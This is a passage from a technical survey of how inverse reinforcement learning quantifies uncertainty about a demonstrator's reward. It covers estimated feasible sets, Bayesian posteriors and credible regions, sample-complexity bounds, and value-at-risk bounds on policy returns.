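More data solve the problem if the two actions have different effects, though the number of samples needed depends on the size of the difference. If a₁ and a₂ have exactly the same effect, every state reward is feasible, but random error almost always makes one action look slightly more likely to reach plus. The plug-in set therefore excludes about half of the feasible rewards, however much data the learner collects.

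Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps when the reward must be the same at every step, and when every untaken action must be worse than the demonstrator's by a minimum margin. In the second case, a small error can even leave the estimated set empty.

### A close set can miss the true reward

Even where continuity holds, an accurate estimate may not contain the true reward. In the example with rewards on actions, suppose the true reward is 1 for plus and −1 for minus, with no bonus for either action. The estimated set contains a reward within 0.02 of the true one, which is close enough for an accuracy of 0.1. But the set does not contain the true reward, because a₂ is slightly better than a₁ under the estimated transitions.

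Estimation error is most likely to exclude the true reward when that reward is near the boundary of the feasible set, where the demonstrator only just prefers its action. If the demonstrator randomises between two actions with different effects, exact optimality requires their Q-values to be equal. Nearly any error in the estimated transition probabilities changes this equation, and the true reward will usually violate the changed equation.

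For containment, the direction of the error matters. Kim and colleagues use a one-sided Hausdorff distance, which measures how far rewards in the data-based set can be from the true feasible set. They show that this distance goes to zero as the largest suboptimality of an optimal policy under any reward in the data-based set goes to zero. However, the distance can be small even if the data-based set omits almost every feasible reward.

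The two-sided guarantee allows a simple fix, which is to add to F̂ every reward within ε of one of its members. With probability at least 1−δ, the enlarged set contains all of F, and therefore the true reward if the demonstrator is optimal. The δ accounts only for sampling error, not for a wrong demonstrator model.

### Learning from recorded data

In most applications, the learner has only a fixed data set, such as a log of past trips, and can't test what would have happened after a different action. Lazzati and colleagues study this offline setting with two sets of trajectories, one from a deterministic demonstrator and one from a "behaviour policy" that may explore more widely. They assume that in every state the demonstrator visits, the behaviour policy sometimes takes the same action as the demonstrator.

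If the behaviour policy never tries an action, where that action leads cannot be learned from its data, however much is collected. Lazzati and colleagues give a two-step example in their later work on reward compatibility. From the starting state, action a₁ always leads to state 1, while action a₂ could lead to either state 1 or state 2, depending on the world. The behaviour policy and the demonstrator always choose a₁, so the data are identical in both worlds. A reward of 1 in the starting state and state 2, and 0 in state 1, is feasible if a₂ leads to state 1, because the demonstrator loses nothing by choosing a₁. The same reward is infeasible if a₂ leads to state 2, because the demonstrator then gives up a reward of 1.

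Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that the data can determine. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition model consistent with unlimited data from the two policies. The outer set contains those that are feasible under at least one such model:

inner set ⊆ F ⊆ outer set

They prove that these are the largest learnable subset and the smallest learnable superset of F. If the behaviour policy covers every state, action and step, all three sets are equal. In the example, suppose we know that a₂ leads to state 1 or state 2 but not how likely each is. With rewards on states only, the inner set contains only rewards that make state 1 at least as good as state 2. The outer set contains every reward, because a₂ might lead to state 1 for certain, in which case the demonstrator's choice makes no difference.

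Lazzati and colleagues' basic algorithm, IRLO, estimates the two sets by the plug-in method. With finite data it has the weakness described above, so its estimated outer set can miss feasible rewards. Their second algorithm, PIRLO, prevents this by allowing for sampling error:

1. It estimates the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities from the data.
2. It builds a confidence set of transition models. For each action in the data, the model's next-state probabilities must be close to the observed frequencies. Where there are no data, they can be almost anything.
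3. For each candidate reward, it computes the highest and lowest Q-values that these models allow.
4. It puts the reward in the inner set if the demonstrator's action is at least as good as every alternative even when its own Q-value is as low as possible and theirs are as high as possible.
5. It puts the reward in the outer set if the demonstrator's action could be at least as good when its own Q-value is as high as possible and theirs are as low as possible.

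Steps 4 and 5 may use different transition models for the two sides of a comparison, even though only one model can be true. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger than necessary, but it keeps the computation manageable. With probability at least 1−δ, the feasible set still contains the inner set and lies within the outer set.

PIRLO thus sorts rewards into those that are almost certainly feasible, those that are almost certainly not, and those that remain undecided given the data. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using it to check rewards that other IRL methods produce, and try this on highway driving data. The inner set is useful for this because a reward in it makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal with high confidence. But the true reward may well be among the undecided ones. Only the outer set contains it with high confidence, and only if the demonstrator is optimal.

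### The price of the outer set

Empty inner sets and outer sets that contain every reward would satisfy the inclusion guarantee trivially, so Lazzati and colleagues also require both estimates to be accurate. Their distance averages the differences between two rewards over the behaviour policy's visits, and takes the largest difference where it never goes. Up to logarithmic factors, IRLO needs a number of behaviour trajectories of at most order

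(H³Z log(1/δ)/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S_max) + log(1/δ)/log(1/(1−m))

Here Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy covers, S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, and m is the probability of its rarest combination. The last term is the amount of data needed to see every combination at least once. The required number of demonstrator trajectories doesn't depend on ε, because the learner needs only one observation of each state the demonstrator visits.

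PIRLO has the same bound plus an extra term:

(H⁶ log(1/δ)/(m_E ε²)) · (log(1/δ) + S_max)

m_E is the probability that the behaviour policy visits the rarest combination on the demonstrator's route. Suppose the task has ten steps, the behaviour policy covers 200 combinations, and m_E is 1 percent. The extra term is then 500 times IRLO's main term. These are upper bounds, and Lazzati and colleagues have no matching lower bounds for the offline setting, so the real price of the guarantee may be smaller.

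Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the only data are recordings of a deterministic demonstrator, the easiest data to collect, every reward in the inner set must give the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. The problem is that these recordings don't show where the other actions lead. They might lead exactly where the demonstrator's action does, in which case the actions differ only in their immediate reward.

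This excludes rewards under which the demonstrator accepts a lower immediate reward for a later benefit. In the two-state problem, suppose that moving from state 1 gives a reward of −0.5, staying there gives 0, and every step in state 2 gives 1. Moving is then optimal, but an observer who has seen only the demonstrator doesn't know where the other action leads. If it also led to state 2, moving would be a mistake, so this reward can't be in the inner set even when it is the true one. Much of the appeal of IRL is that it can explain an immediate loss by a later benefit, which the inner set can't do without data on other actions. If the learner knows where an untaken action leads, and that action has a different effect from the demonstrator's, the inner set includes some rewards that give the untaken action more immediate reward.

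### Many states

A driving problem may have millions of states or a continuum of them, too many to query each one even once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common remedy is to assume a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, so that the learner can generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that this assumption is not enough for estimating the feasible set.

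A learner may have to query every state to identify the feasible set, even when the reward has only one unknown parameter. For example, a one-step problem might have S states, two actions, and a single feature that equals 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂ in every state. The reward is then θ for a₁ and 0 for a₂, where θ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator always chooses a₁, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it chooses a₂ in one state and a₁ in the others, only θ = 0 makes all of its choices optimal. A learner that has seen a₁ in all but one state can't tell which of these sets is right until it checks the last one, so it needs at least S queries in the worst case.

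The difficulty comes from the demonstrator's policy, because the linear structure applies only to the rewards and transitions. If the learner already knows the policy, Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm whose complexity depends on d and not on S. The feasible set also usually contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can list them all.

### Scoring rewards by regret

In the one-step problem, a single unusual choice among a million states rules out every positive θ. Yet at θ = 1, if all states are equally likely, that choice costs the demonstrator only a millionth of a unit on average. Reward compatibility, which Lazzati and colleagues introduce in the same paper, uses this cost as a score. The score of a reward r is the demonstrator's regret under it:

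regret(r) = J∗(r) − J^E(r)

J∗(r) is the best possible expected return under r, and J^E(r) is the demonstrator's. The feasible set consists of the rewards with zero regret.

Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with someone who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two. Neither reward is feasible, but the first has a regret of only 0.01, while the second has a regret of 1.

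The CATY-IRL algorithm takes one candidate reward r at a time and reports whether its estimated regret is below a threshold. It explores the environment in advance, without using any particular reward. It then estimates J^E(r) by the average return of the demonstrations under r, estimates J∗(r) by planning with the exploration data, and subtracts the first estimate from the second to get the regret. With enough data, there is a probability of at least 1−δ that every estimated regret is within ε of the true one.

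This makes it easy to avoid rejecting the true reward. If the algorithm accepts every candidate whose estimated regret is at most ε, then with probability at least 1−δ it accepts every feasible reward and none with a true regret above 2ε. The analyst can set a similar tolerance for a demonstrator known to be somewhat suboptimal.

For a linear MDP, the bounds on the number of demonstrations and exploration episodes depend on d but not on S. For a small, unstructured problem, exploration takes at most about (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues' 2024 paper proves a matching lower bound.

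Evaluating a few candidate rewards takes far fewer demonstrations, because the learner only has to estimate an average return for each. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 demonstrations of a ten-step task are enough to estimate the average return under one reward to within 0.5 with 97.5 percent probability. This number does not depend on how many states the task has.

Offline data again leave J∗(r) uncertain, since the best policy might use untried actions. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest regret that the possible transition models allow. To avoid excluding the true reward, a learner should use the lowest regret, for the same reason it should use PIRLO's outer set.

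A regret threshold has the same problem with scale as Euclidean distance. Dividing the second muffin reward by 100 lowers its regret from 1 to 0.01, the same as the first one's. At any positive threshold, the accepted set contains a scaled-down copy of every reward, including the opposite of the true one. Enlarging the plug-in set by ε has the same effect, because the zero reward is always feasible and every sufficiently small reward is close to it. An analyst can avoid this by first rescaling each candidate so that its best and worst policies differ in return by 1. The threshold then limits the fraction of that difference that the demonstrator gives up.

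## Posterior distributions over rewards and their credible regions

Unlike the feasible set, Bayesian IRL gives each reward a probability. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior over rewards and treat every observed action as evidence about the demonstrator's reward.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

If the learner has no prior beliefs about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior p(R) that is uniform over a fixed range for the reward of each state. If most states probably have rewards near zero, they prefer a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero. A prior can also correlate the rewards of different states. In an adventure game, for example, whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure, so neighbouring situations tend to have similar rewards. In simulated games, inference using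 a prior with this correlation recovered the rewards more accurately than inference using the uninformed priors.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions under Boltzmann rationality. With Q∗ calculated for the candidate reward R, it is

L(D|R) = ∏ᵢ exp(βQ∗(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(βQ∗(sᵢ,a))

and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

p(R|D) = p(R) L(D|R) / p(D)

The 2007 paper treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although it depends on the reward. Taken literally, this favours rewards that are large everywhere. Adding a positive constant c to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by c/(1−γ), which increases the numerators but leaves the differences between actions unchanged. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) divides by the sum over actions, as above, so the increases cancel.

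### Why sampling requires planning

The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders through a grid of rewards and spends more time where the posterior is higher:

1. Pick a starting reward and find an optimal policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward on the grid.
3. Calculate the current policy's Q-values under the proposal. If some action now beats the policy's choice, find the new optimal policy.
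4. Move to the proposal if its posterior density is higher. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.
5. Return to step 2.

The ratio in step 4 doesn't involve p(D), which would be hard to compute, but it does involve Q∗, so every iteration requires solving a planning problem. Raising the reward of one state can raise the value of every state that leads to it and change the best action in many of them, so the learner can't compute the likelihood directly from the reward. Step 3 reduces the work because the old policy's Q-values are linear in the reward and quick to update as long as that policy remains optimal. When it stops being optimal, the new policy is usually only slightly different.

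Ramachandran and Amir prove that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps the chain needs grows as the square of the number of states N. The proof assumes that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Scaling all rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so they consider this assumption harmless. However, scaling the rewards changes the likelihood, which depends on the product of β and the reward. At a fixed β, the theorem therefore covers only demonstrators whose choices become nearly random as N grows.

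### The noiseless limit

As β grows without limit, the posterior becomes the prior cut down to the feasible set. To see why, divide the top and bottom of one factor of the likelihood by exp(βQ∗(s,a)):

π(a|s) = 1 / Σₐ′ exp(β(Q∗(s,a′) − Q∗(s,a)))

The term for a is always 1. If another action is better, its term grows without limit and the probability of a goes to 0. If a is the only best action, all the other terms go to 0 and the probability of a goes to 1. If m actions tie for best, the probability of each goes to 1/m.

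A reward that makes any observed action suboptimal therefore ends up with a likelihood of zero. Every other reward ends up with a likelihood of 1, apart from those with ties, which normally have no prior probability in total when the prior is continuous. Writing F for the set of rewards under which all observed actions are optimal, we get

p(R|D) → p(R)/Pr(F) if R is in F, and 0 otherwise

F is the feasible set once the demonstrations include every state the demonstrator visits. The formula applies only if F has positive prior probability. If the demonstrator has taken two actions with different effects in the same state, only rewards that give both actions exactly the same value are feasible, and a continuous prior gives those rewards a probability of zero.

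In the two-state problem, suppose the learner sees one choice in each state. The reward (0.25, −0.25), which favours the wrong state, has a likelihood of 0.15 at β = 1 and about 0.0001 at β = 10. The likelihood of the opposite reward, (−0.25, 0.25), rises from 0.37 to 0.98. Under a uniform prior on the square, the posterior approaches a uniform distribution on the triangle where r₂ ≥ r₁ as β grows. A 95 percent credible region for this limiting distribution has to leave out a twentieth of the triangle, even though the observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer any part of it.

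### Reward centroids

The mean of that triangle is (−1/3, 1/3). Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the highest average return over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward, because expected return is linear in the reward. A learner who cares only about the average can therefore plan with the mean reward and ignore the rest of the distribution.

Lazzati and Metelli calculate such means, which they call centroids, without sampling. For an optimal demonstrator, their centroid is the posterior mean in the noiseless limit under a uniform prior. They let rewards depend on actions too, and bound the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards. They adjust the bound on values for each policy so that all deterministic policies are equally probable before the learner has seen any data. They do this because a uniform prior on the cube where all rewards lie between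 −1 and 1 would make some policies more probable than others. In the two-state problem, for example, going to state 1 is optimal in half of the square and going to state 2 is optimal in the other half, while staying wherever one starts is optimal only on the diagonal, which has probability zero.

Each feasible reward is built from a value function V and penalties for untaken actions, so the centroid follows from their averages. V ranges symmetrically around zero, so it averages zero. The penalties range uniformly from zero to their limit, so they average half that limit. After rescaling, the centroid gives 1 to the demonstrator's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions in those states. For the noisy models, the action frequencies replace the penalties, and the centroid is log π(a|s) under maximum causal entropy and log(π(a|s)/maxₐ′ π(a′|s)) under Boltzmann rationality.

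None of these formulas involves the transition probabilities, so recordings of the demonstrator are enough to evaluate them. If the demonstrator is deterministic and visits 50 states, each with at least a 10 percent chance of appearing in a given trajectory, then 70 trajectories give the exact centroid with 95 percent probability.

A drawback of the centroid is that it rewards actions rather than destinations. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10 × 10 grid by reversing the effect of the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions, although they now led the opposite way. Many rewards in the feasible set give a higher value to a particular destination, but these differences cancel out in the average.

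### From samples to a region

The posterior mean does not measure spread, so the learner also needs a credible region. The usual choice is the highest-density region, which contains every reward whose posterior density exceeds some threshold and has the smallest volume of all regions with the same probability. The sampler has already calculated p(R)L(D|R) for each sample, so the threshold for a 95 percent region is the value that 5 percent of the samples fall below. To check whether a new reward belongs to the region, the learner must solve one more planning problem.

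An ellipsoid is easier to describe. With m for the mean of the samples and Σ for their covariance matrix, it contains the rewards that satisfy

(R − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − m) ≤ q

where q is large enough to take in 95 percent of the samples. A third option is to discard the 5 percent of samples with the lowest density and keep the rest as a list. This is convenient for evaluating a policy, because the learner can compute its return under each reward in turn. But under a continuous posterior the true reward will almost never be on the list. The list represents a region without containing all of it.

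The ellipsoid works well if the posterior has one roughly symmetric peak, but IRL posteriors often don't. Bajgar and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid where the demonstrator heads for a corner that ends the task. The corner may have a positive reward, or a mildly negative one if the demonstrator is escaping from something worse. The posterior samples therefore include negative rewards for the corner only when the other states have negative rewards too. Separate intervals for each state would lose this connection and allow a negative reward for the corner with positive rewards elsewhere, which the demonstrator's behaviour contradicts.

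*Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) shows that when a posterior has several peaks, a region around a single centre has to stretch across the improbable gaps between them. The paper's alternative scores each candidate by how close it is to a first batch of posterior samples, with nearby samples counting most. The region includes the candidate unless its score is among the lowest 5 percent of scores in a second batch. If the samples are independent, the region's expected posterior probability is at least 95 percent, whatever the shape of the posterior. With 1,000 samples in the second batch and no tied scores, there is a 95 percent chance that the region's actual probability is within about five percentage points of the target. Markov chain samples are correlated, so the analyst has to thin them first.

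Bariletto and colleagues developed the method for clustering, but it needs only a measure of distance. With STARC as the distance, any two rewards that rank all policies in the same order would both be inside the region or both be outside it. The guarantee is about posterior probability, so it does not correct a bad prior or a bad model of the demonstrator.

### Fifteen choices out of twenty

The two-option problem is small enough to do by hand. Let β = 1 and suppose the demonstrator chooses a 15 times in 20. The log-likelihood is

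15 log p + 5 log(1−p), with p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ))

It is highest at p = 0.75, so the estimate is θ = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The curvature of the log-likelihood there is −20 × 0.75 × 0.25 = −3.75, which gives a standard error of 1/√3.75 ≈ 0.52. Under a flat prior, the posterior is roughly normal with this centre and spread, and the approximate 95 percent interval is

1.10 ± 1.01, or 0.09 to 2.11

The learner can be fairly sure that the demonstrator prefers a, but is less sure how strongly. The demonstrator would choose a in 52 percent of choices at the lower end of the interval and in 89 percent at the upper end. With only 20 choices, the normal approximation is slightly off. The exact posterior has a longer upper tail, and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are about 0.18 and 2.30.

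### The region depends on the coordinates

The learner could describe the same posterior using the choice probability p instead of θ. The density then peaks at p = 0.78, which corresponds to θ = 1.25, not 1.10, even though the learner's beliefs haven't changed. The peak moves because density is probability per unit of length, and a unit of θ covers a smaller range of p when p is near 1, which raises the density there. A highest-density region in p therefore contains somewhat different preferences from one in θ. The interval between two percentiles contains the same preferences in either variable, but it has no obvious equivalent for a reward with many components.

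For larger problems, Bajgar and colleagues give the factor that converts a density over rewards into a density over Q-values:

p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) det(I − γP̄)

P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next under the optimal policy for R. In the two-state problem with rewards on actions and γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 if staying is optimal in both states and 0.19 if moving is optimal in both. Two rewards with equal density can therefore have Q-values whose densities differ by a factor of 19, and a highest-density region in Q-values would exclude the reward that favours staying before the one that favours moving. If the data leave only one possible optimal policy, the determinant is the same for all remaining rewards, so ranking them by density gives the same order in either case.

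Normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose we draw rewards uniformly from the triangle and remove their scale by dividing each one by its largest absolute entry. The rewards then lie on the edge of the square with uniform density. If we divide by Euclidean length instead, they lie on a circle, and the density is twice as high towards the square's corners as along the axes. This change of norm alone makes the highest-density region first leave out the rewards nearest to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the two simplest explanations of the behaviour ("state 2 is good" and "state 1 is bad").

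Ranking rewards by likelihood doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates multiplies the prior and posterior densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, and that ratio is proportional to the likelihood. But rewards that explain the data equally well get the same rank, so any region that includes only some of them relies on the prior or on a convention.

### Larger problems

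Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 sampler, ValueWalk, avoids repeated planning by working backwards. It proposes a set of optimal Q-values and calculates the reward from them:

R(s,a) = Q∗(s,a) − γE[maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′)]

Computing R from Q∗ takes a single step, while computing Q∗ from R requires solving for the best behaviour. The calculation also yields gradients, which let the sampler make long moves that still land on probable rewards. On a grid with 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds per effectively independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.77. At those rates, 1,000 samples would take nearly three days with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. Much of the gain comes from the gradients alone, since a version of PolicyWalk that used them took 18 seconds per sample.

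Given enough time, ValueWalk samples from essentially the true posterior in a small problem with known transitions. On the 3 × 3 grid, its samples did not differ significantly from PolicyWalk's in any state. On tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, it approximates the Q-function with a parametric model. Each run took 2 to 19 hours. These tasks had no reference posterior, so Bajgar and colleagues checked the learned policy's return and how well it predicted unseen actions.

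*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids planning by approximating the likelihood. The method estimates how probable an action is under a candidate reward from how demonstrators with similar rewards behaved in similar situations, so it requires earlier tasks with known rewards. The tests ranged from a 2 × 2 grid to a simulator of sepsis treatment with 46 measurements per state, which the method compressed into three features. On a 5 × 5 grid with a separate reward for each of the 25 states, it found the goal but got some of the other rewards wrong.

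Mandyam and colleagues judged the posterior by the value of the resulting policies and by how tightly it concentrated around the true reward. The second criterion is questionable in IRL because, as they prove, the posterior given unlimited data concentrates on the whole class of rewards that produce the same behaviour. If it concentrates on a single member of that class, the extra precision must come from the prior or the approximation.

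Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. They choose a simple family of distributions, usually normal ones, and find the member that best fits the posterior. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) fits a normal distribution to each reward but keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. Because the rewards must agree with that one estimate, their spread is too small. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fits a joint normal distribution to the Q-values and derives the rewards from it. This requires approximating the maximum over actions and the average choice probability.

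Bajgar and Tisnikar's team compared the spread of the new method's and AVRIL's posteriors on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, using samples from ValueWalk as the reference. The average distance from the reference distribution was 0.49 for the new method and 1.70 for AVRIL, whose nominal 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in only 52 percent of states. The team was promoting a competitor to AVRIL, but it tuned AVRIL's main setting in AVRIL's favour. That setting controls how closely rewards must match Q-values, and it strongly affects the posterior. On a 3 × 3 grid, a value of 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while 0.5 reduced the spread to almost nothing in eight of nine states.

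The new method still seems less accurate in the tails, which determine where a 95 percent region ends. The team also trained policies to do well in the worst 10 percent of cases under the posterior. When evaluated under the reference posterior, policies based on the new method scored 50 and those based on ValueWalk scored 62, on a scale where 100 is the best possible return under the true reward.

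Q-based variational IRL can also learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. From 20 demonstrations it scored 19.7 at Pong, against 20.0 for a strong imitation method with no posterior. On Atari, as on the spacecraft and driving tasks, the team measured only returns and how well the method predicted unseen actions. The training objective for these larger problems also gives the prior an adjustable weight, which Bayes' theorem would fix. The posterior's spread therefore depends partly on a tuning choice, and good returns do not show that the spread is correct.

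Language-model researchers also use posteriors over rewards, but they usually infer them from preferences between answers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations in its context. The earlier work it builds on measured the calibration of fine-tuned models, scores on the benchmark RewardBench, and whether uncertainty estimates stop a system from exploiting errors in its learned reward. These are useful tests of predictions and outputs, but testing a credible region for the reward itself requires knowing the true reward, which researchers know for a random grid but not for a human user.

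## How the confidence level sets the size of the set

Reporting a set of rewards requires choosing an acceptable risk of missing the true reward. For an estimated feasible set, this risk is the failure probability δ. For a credible region, it is α, the posterior probability left outside the region. Reducing the risk requires a larger set or more data, and the size of the increase depends on the kind of set and the number of reward dimensions.

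### Certainty is cheap, accuracy is expensive

Metelli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, their uniform-sampling algorithm reaches accuracy ε after at most this many samples:

(8H³SA/ε²) · ( log(SAH/δ) + (S−1)C )

C = log( e/(S−1) + (8eH²/((S−1)ε²)) · (log(SAH/δ) + 4e) )

With ten states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4.02 billion samples at δ = 0.1. Cutting δ to 0.01 raises it to 4.13 billion, an increase of 2.6 percent. Halving ε instead, with δ still at 0.1, raises it to 17.7 billion, 4.4 times the original number.

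Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises log(SAH/δ) only from 8.3 to 10.6, while the other term in the brackets is about 117. The two terms become equal only when δ is around 10⁻⁵⁶.

When the data set is fixed, lowering δ increases the guaranteed error. With about ten million samples for each state, action and step, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the error by 0.8 percent, and cutting it from 0.1 to one in a million increases the error by 4 percent.

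These figures may understate how much a higher confidence level increases the number of samples needed, because they come from an upper bound with loose constants. In Metelli and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to tasks of at least 12 steps, the necessary number of samples is proportional to ½log(1/δ) + S/5. With ten states, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises that number by 27 percent, while halving ε still quadruples it.

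### The radius of a credible region

If the posterior is normal and the learner returns an ellipsoid around its mean, the ellipsoid extends the same number of standard deviations from the centre in every direction. That number is the square root of the chi-squared quantile at the chosen confidence level, with as many degrees of freedom as the reward has dimensions.

| Level | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
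|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 3.67 | 10.57 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 4.28 | 11.15 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 4.82 | 11.65 |

In one dimension, raising the level from 80 to 99 percent doubles the width of the interval. In ten dimensions it adds only 31 percent to the radius. The number of dimensions affects the radius more than the level does, and an 80 percent region in ten dimensions extends further than a 99 percent interval in one, because small deviations in many directions add up. A typical draw from a ten-dimensional normal distribution is already about three standard deviations from the centre, so any region that contains most of the probability has to extend further than that. Although the radius changes modestly in ten dimensions, the 99 percent region has about 15 times the volume of the 80 percent region.

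In the two-option problem, the learner's conclusion from 15 choices of a in 20 can depend on the confidence level. The 80 percent interval, 0.44 to 1.76, and the 95 percent interval, 0.09 to 2.11, both lie entirely above zero, so at either level the learner concludes that the demonstrator prefers a. The 99 percent interval, −0.23 to 2.43, includes zero, so at that level the learner can't tell which option the demonstrator prefers. The learner would need about 73 percent more observations to make the 99 percent interval as narrow as the current 95 percent interval.

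### The level cannot remove ambiguity

In the two-state problem, the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and the transitions exactly, so ε and δ could both be zero. The feasible set would still be half of the square.

Lowering the confidence level shrinks a credible region in an ambiguous direction only by excluding more rewards that fit the data equally well. In the noisy version of the problem with β = 2, the feasible set is a line segment along which r₁ ranges from −1 to −0.22. Under a uniform prior on the square, more observations concentrate the posterior on this segment but leave it uniform along its length. The 95 percent interval for r₁ therefore approaches a length of 0.74 and the 80 percent interval a length of 0.62, and more data cannot shrink either one further. The two lengths differ only because the confidence levels differ, so the difference gives no information about the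 demonstrator.

### Covering the reward and bounding a return

A learner often needs a guarantee about one policy, and a region that covers the reward is a wasteful way to get it. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward. Let d be the vector of the policy's expected discounted visits to each state and action. If the posterior is normal with mean m and covariance Σ, the return is also normal, with mean m·d and standard deviation

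σ = √(dᵀΣd)

The return has a 95 percent chance of exceeding m·d − 1.645σ. This is a value-at-risk bound, a quantile of the posterior distribution of a policy's return or regret. The multiplier is 1.645 regardless of how many dimensions the reward has.

The alternative is to find the reward in the 95 percent ellipsoid under which the policy does worst. In ten dimensions, the policy's return under that reward is m·d − 4.28σ. A normal variable falls that far below its mean only about once in 100,000 draws, so a learner who wanted 95 percent confidence in this policy gets a lower bound on its return that holds with about 99.999 percent probability.

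In exchange, the ellipsoid gives a guarantee for every policy at once. If it contains the true reward, each policy's true return is at least its lowest return over the rewards in the ellipsoid. A guarantee like this is necessary for publishing bounds on many policies that must all hold simultaneously, but not for deploying a single policy.

Researchers first made this argument for uncertain dynamics, where the learner knows the reward but not the transition probabilities. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) studies planners that prepare for the worst transition model in a set. Such a set usually contains the true model with high probability, which protects all policies and value functions at once. The paper shows that it is enough to protect the policy the planner will use. In a simulation with five possible next states and a 95 percent target, bounds from credible and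 confidence regions never exceeded the true value, while bounds from a set tailored to the relevant value function exceeded it 5 percent of the time, the rate the target permits.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the ratio between the two kinds of set when data are plentiful. In at least one direction, a credible region for the next-state probabilities extends further than the set implied by value-at-risk, by a factor of at least

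√(chi-squared quantile with S−1 degrees of freedom) / (normal quantile)

With 11 states and a 95 percent level, this ratio is 4.28/1.645, or 2.6, the same as for a ten-dimensional reward. The practical gain varied by task. In an inventory-management simulation, the value-at-risk method's policy had a fifth-percentile return of 458, compared with 199 to 454 for policies planned with four types of credible region. On a small river-swimming task, all of these methods scored between 67 and 69.

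Both papers concern dynamics and do not test uncertain rewards. The argument is simpler for rewards, because returns are linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Finding the policy with the best value-at-risk is NP-hard when the dynamics are uncertain, but it is a convex problem when the dynamics are known and the posterior over rewards is normal. The problem is then to maximise m·d − 1.645σ over the visits d that some policy can achieve, where m is the posterior mean reward and σ is the posterior standard deviation of the policy's return.

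### Choosing the policy after seeing the set

A learner normally picks its policy after seeing the data, often because the policy's bound looks good. The posterior probability that the chosen policy's return exceeds its own 95 percent bound is still 95 percent. This is because the posterior is conditioned on the data, and any rule for choosing a policy from fixed data picks one particular policy.

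Coverage over repeated samples is more easily lost when the policy is chosen by comparing bounds computed from the same data. Suppose a procedure bounds each policy's return correctly in 95 percent of data sets. The policy with the highest bound is disproportionately likely to be one whose bound is too high on this particular data set. With 20 policies and independent errors, at least one bound fails in 64 percent of data sets. Requiring a confidence set to contain the true reward is stricter than requiring each bound to hold separately, but it is justified here because all the bounds derived from the set hold whenever it contains the true reward.

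The selection problem can return in the Bayesian case when the learner approximates the posterior with simulated samples. If it tries thousands of policies on the same few hundred samples, the best-scoring policy will win partly because it suits those samples. Evaluating the chosen policy on a fresh batch of posterior samples gives a valid bound.

### Value-at-risk in inverse reinforcement learning

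Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought value-at-risk bounds to IRL. They bound a policy's regret, which is not linear in the reward because the best policy changes with it, so they estimate the quantile from samples:

1. Draw rewards from the posterior. Each is a weighted sum of known features, with the absolute weights adding up to 1.
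2. Calculate the policy's regret under each reward.
3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the regret at the chosen quantile, moved up a little to allow for the limited number of samples.

The last step uses the fact that the number of samples below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution. For N samples, a quantile level q and 95 percent confidence in the estimate, Brown and Niekum report the regret with rank

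Nq + 1.645√(Nq(1−q)) − ½, rounded up

With 1,000 samples and q = 0.95, the adjusted estimate is the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. If the samples are independent, at least 59 are needed before even the largest regret is a valid estimate at this confidence, and at least 299 for the 99 percent quantile. This second confidence level concerns only simulation error, so more computing time can make the adjustment negligible. It doesn't affect how much information the demonstrations provide.

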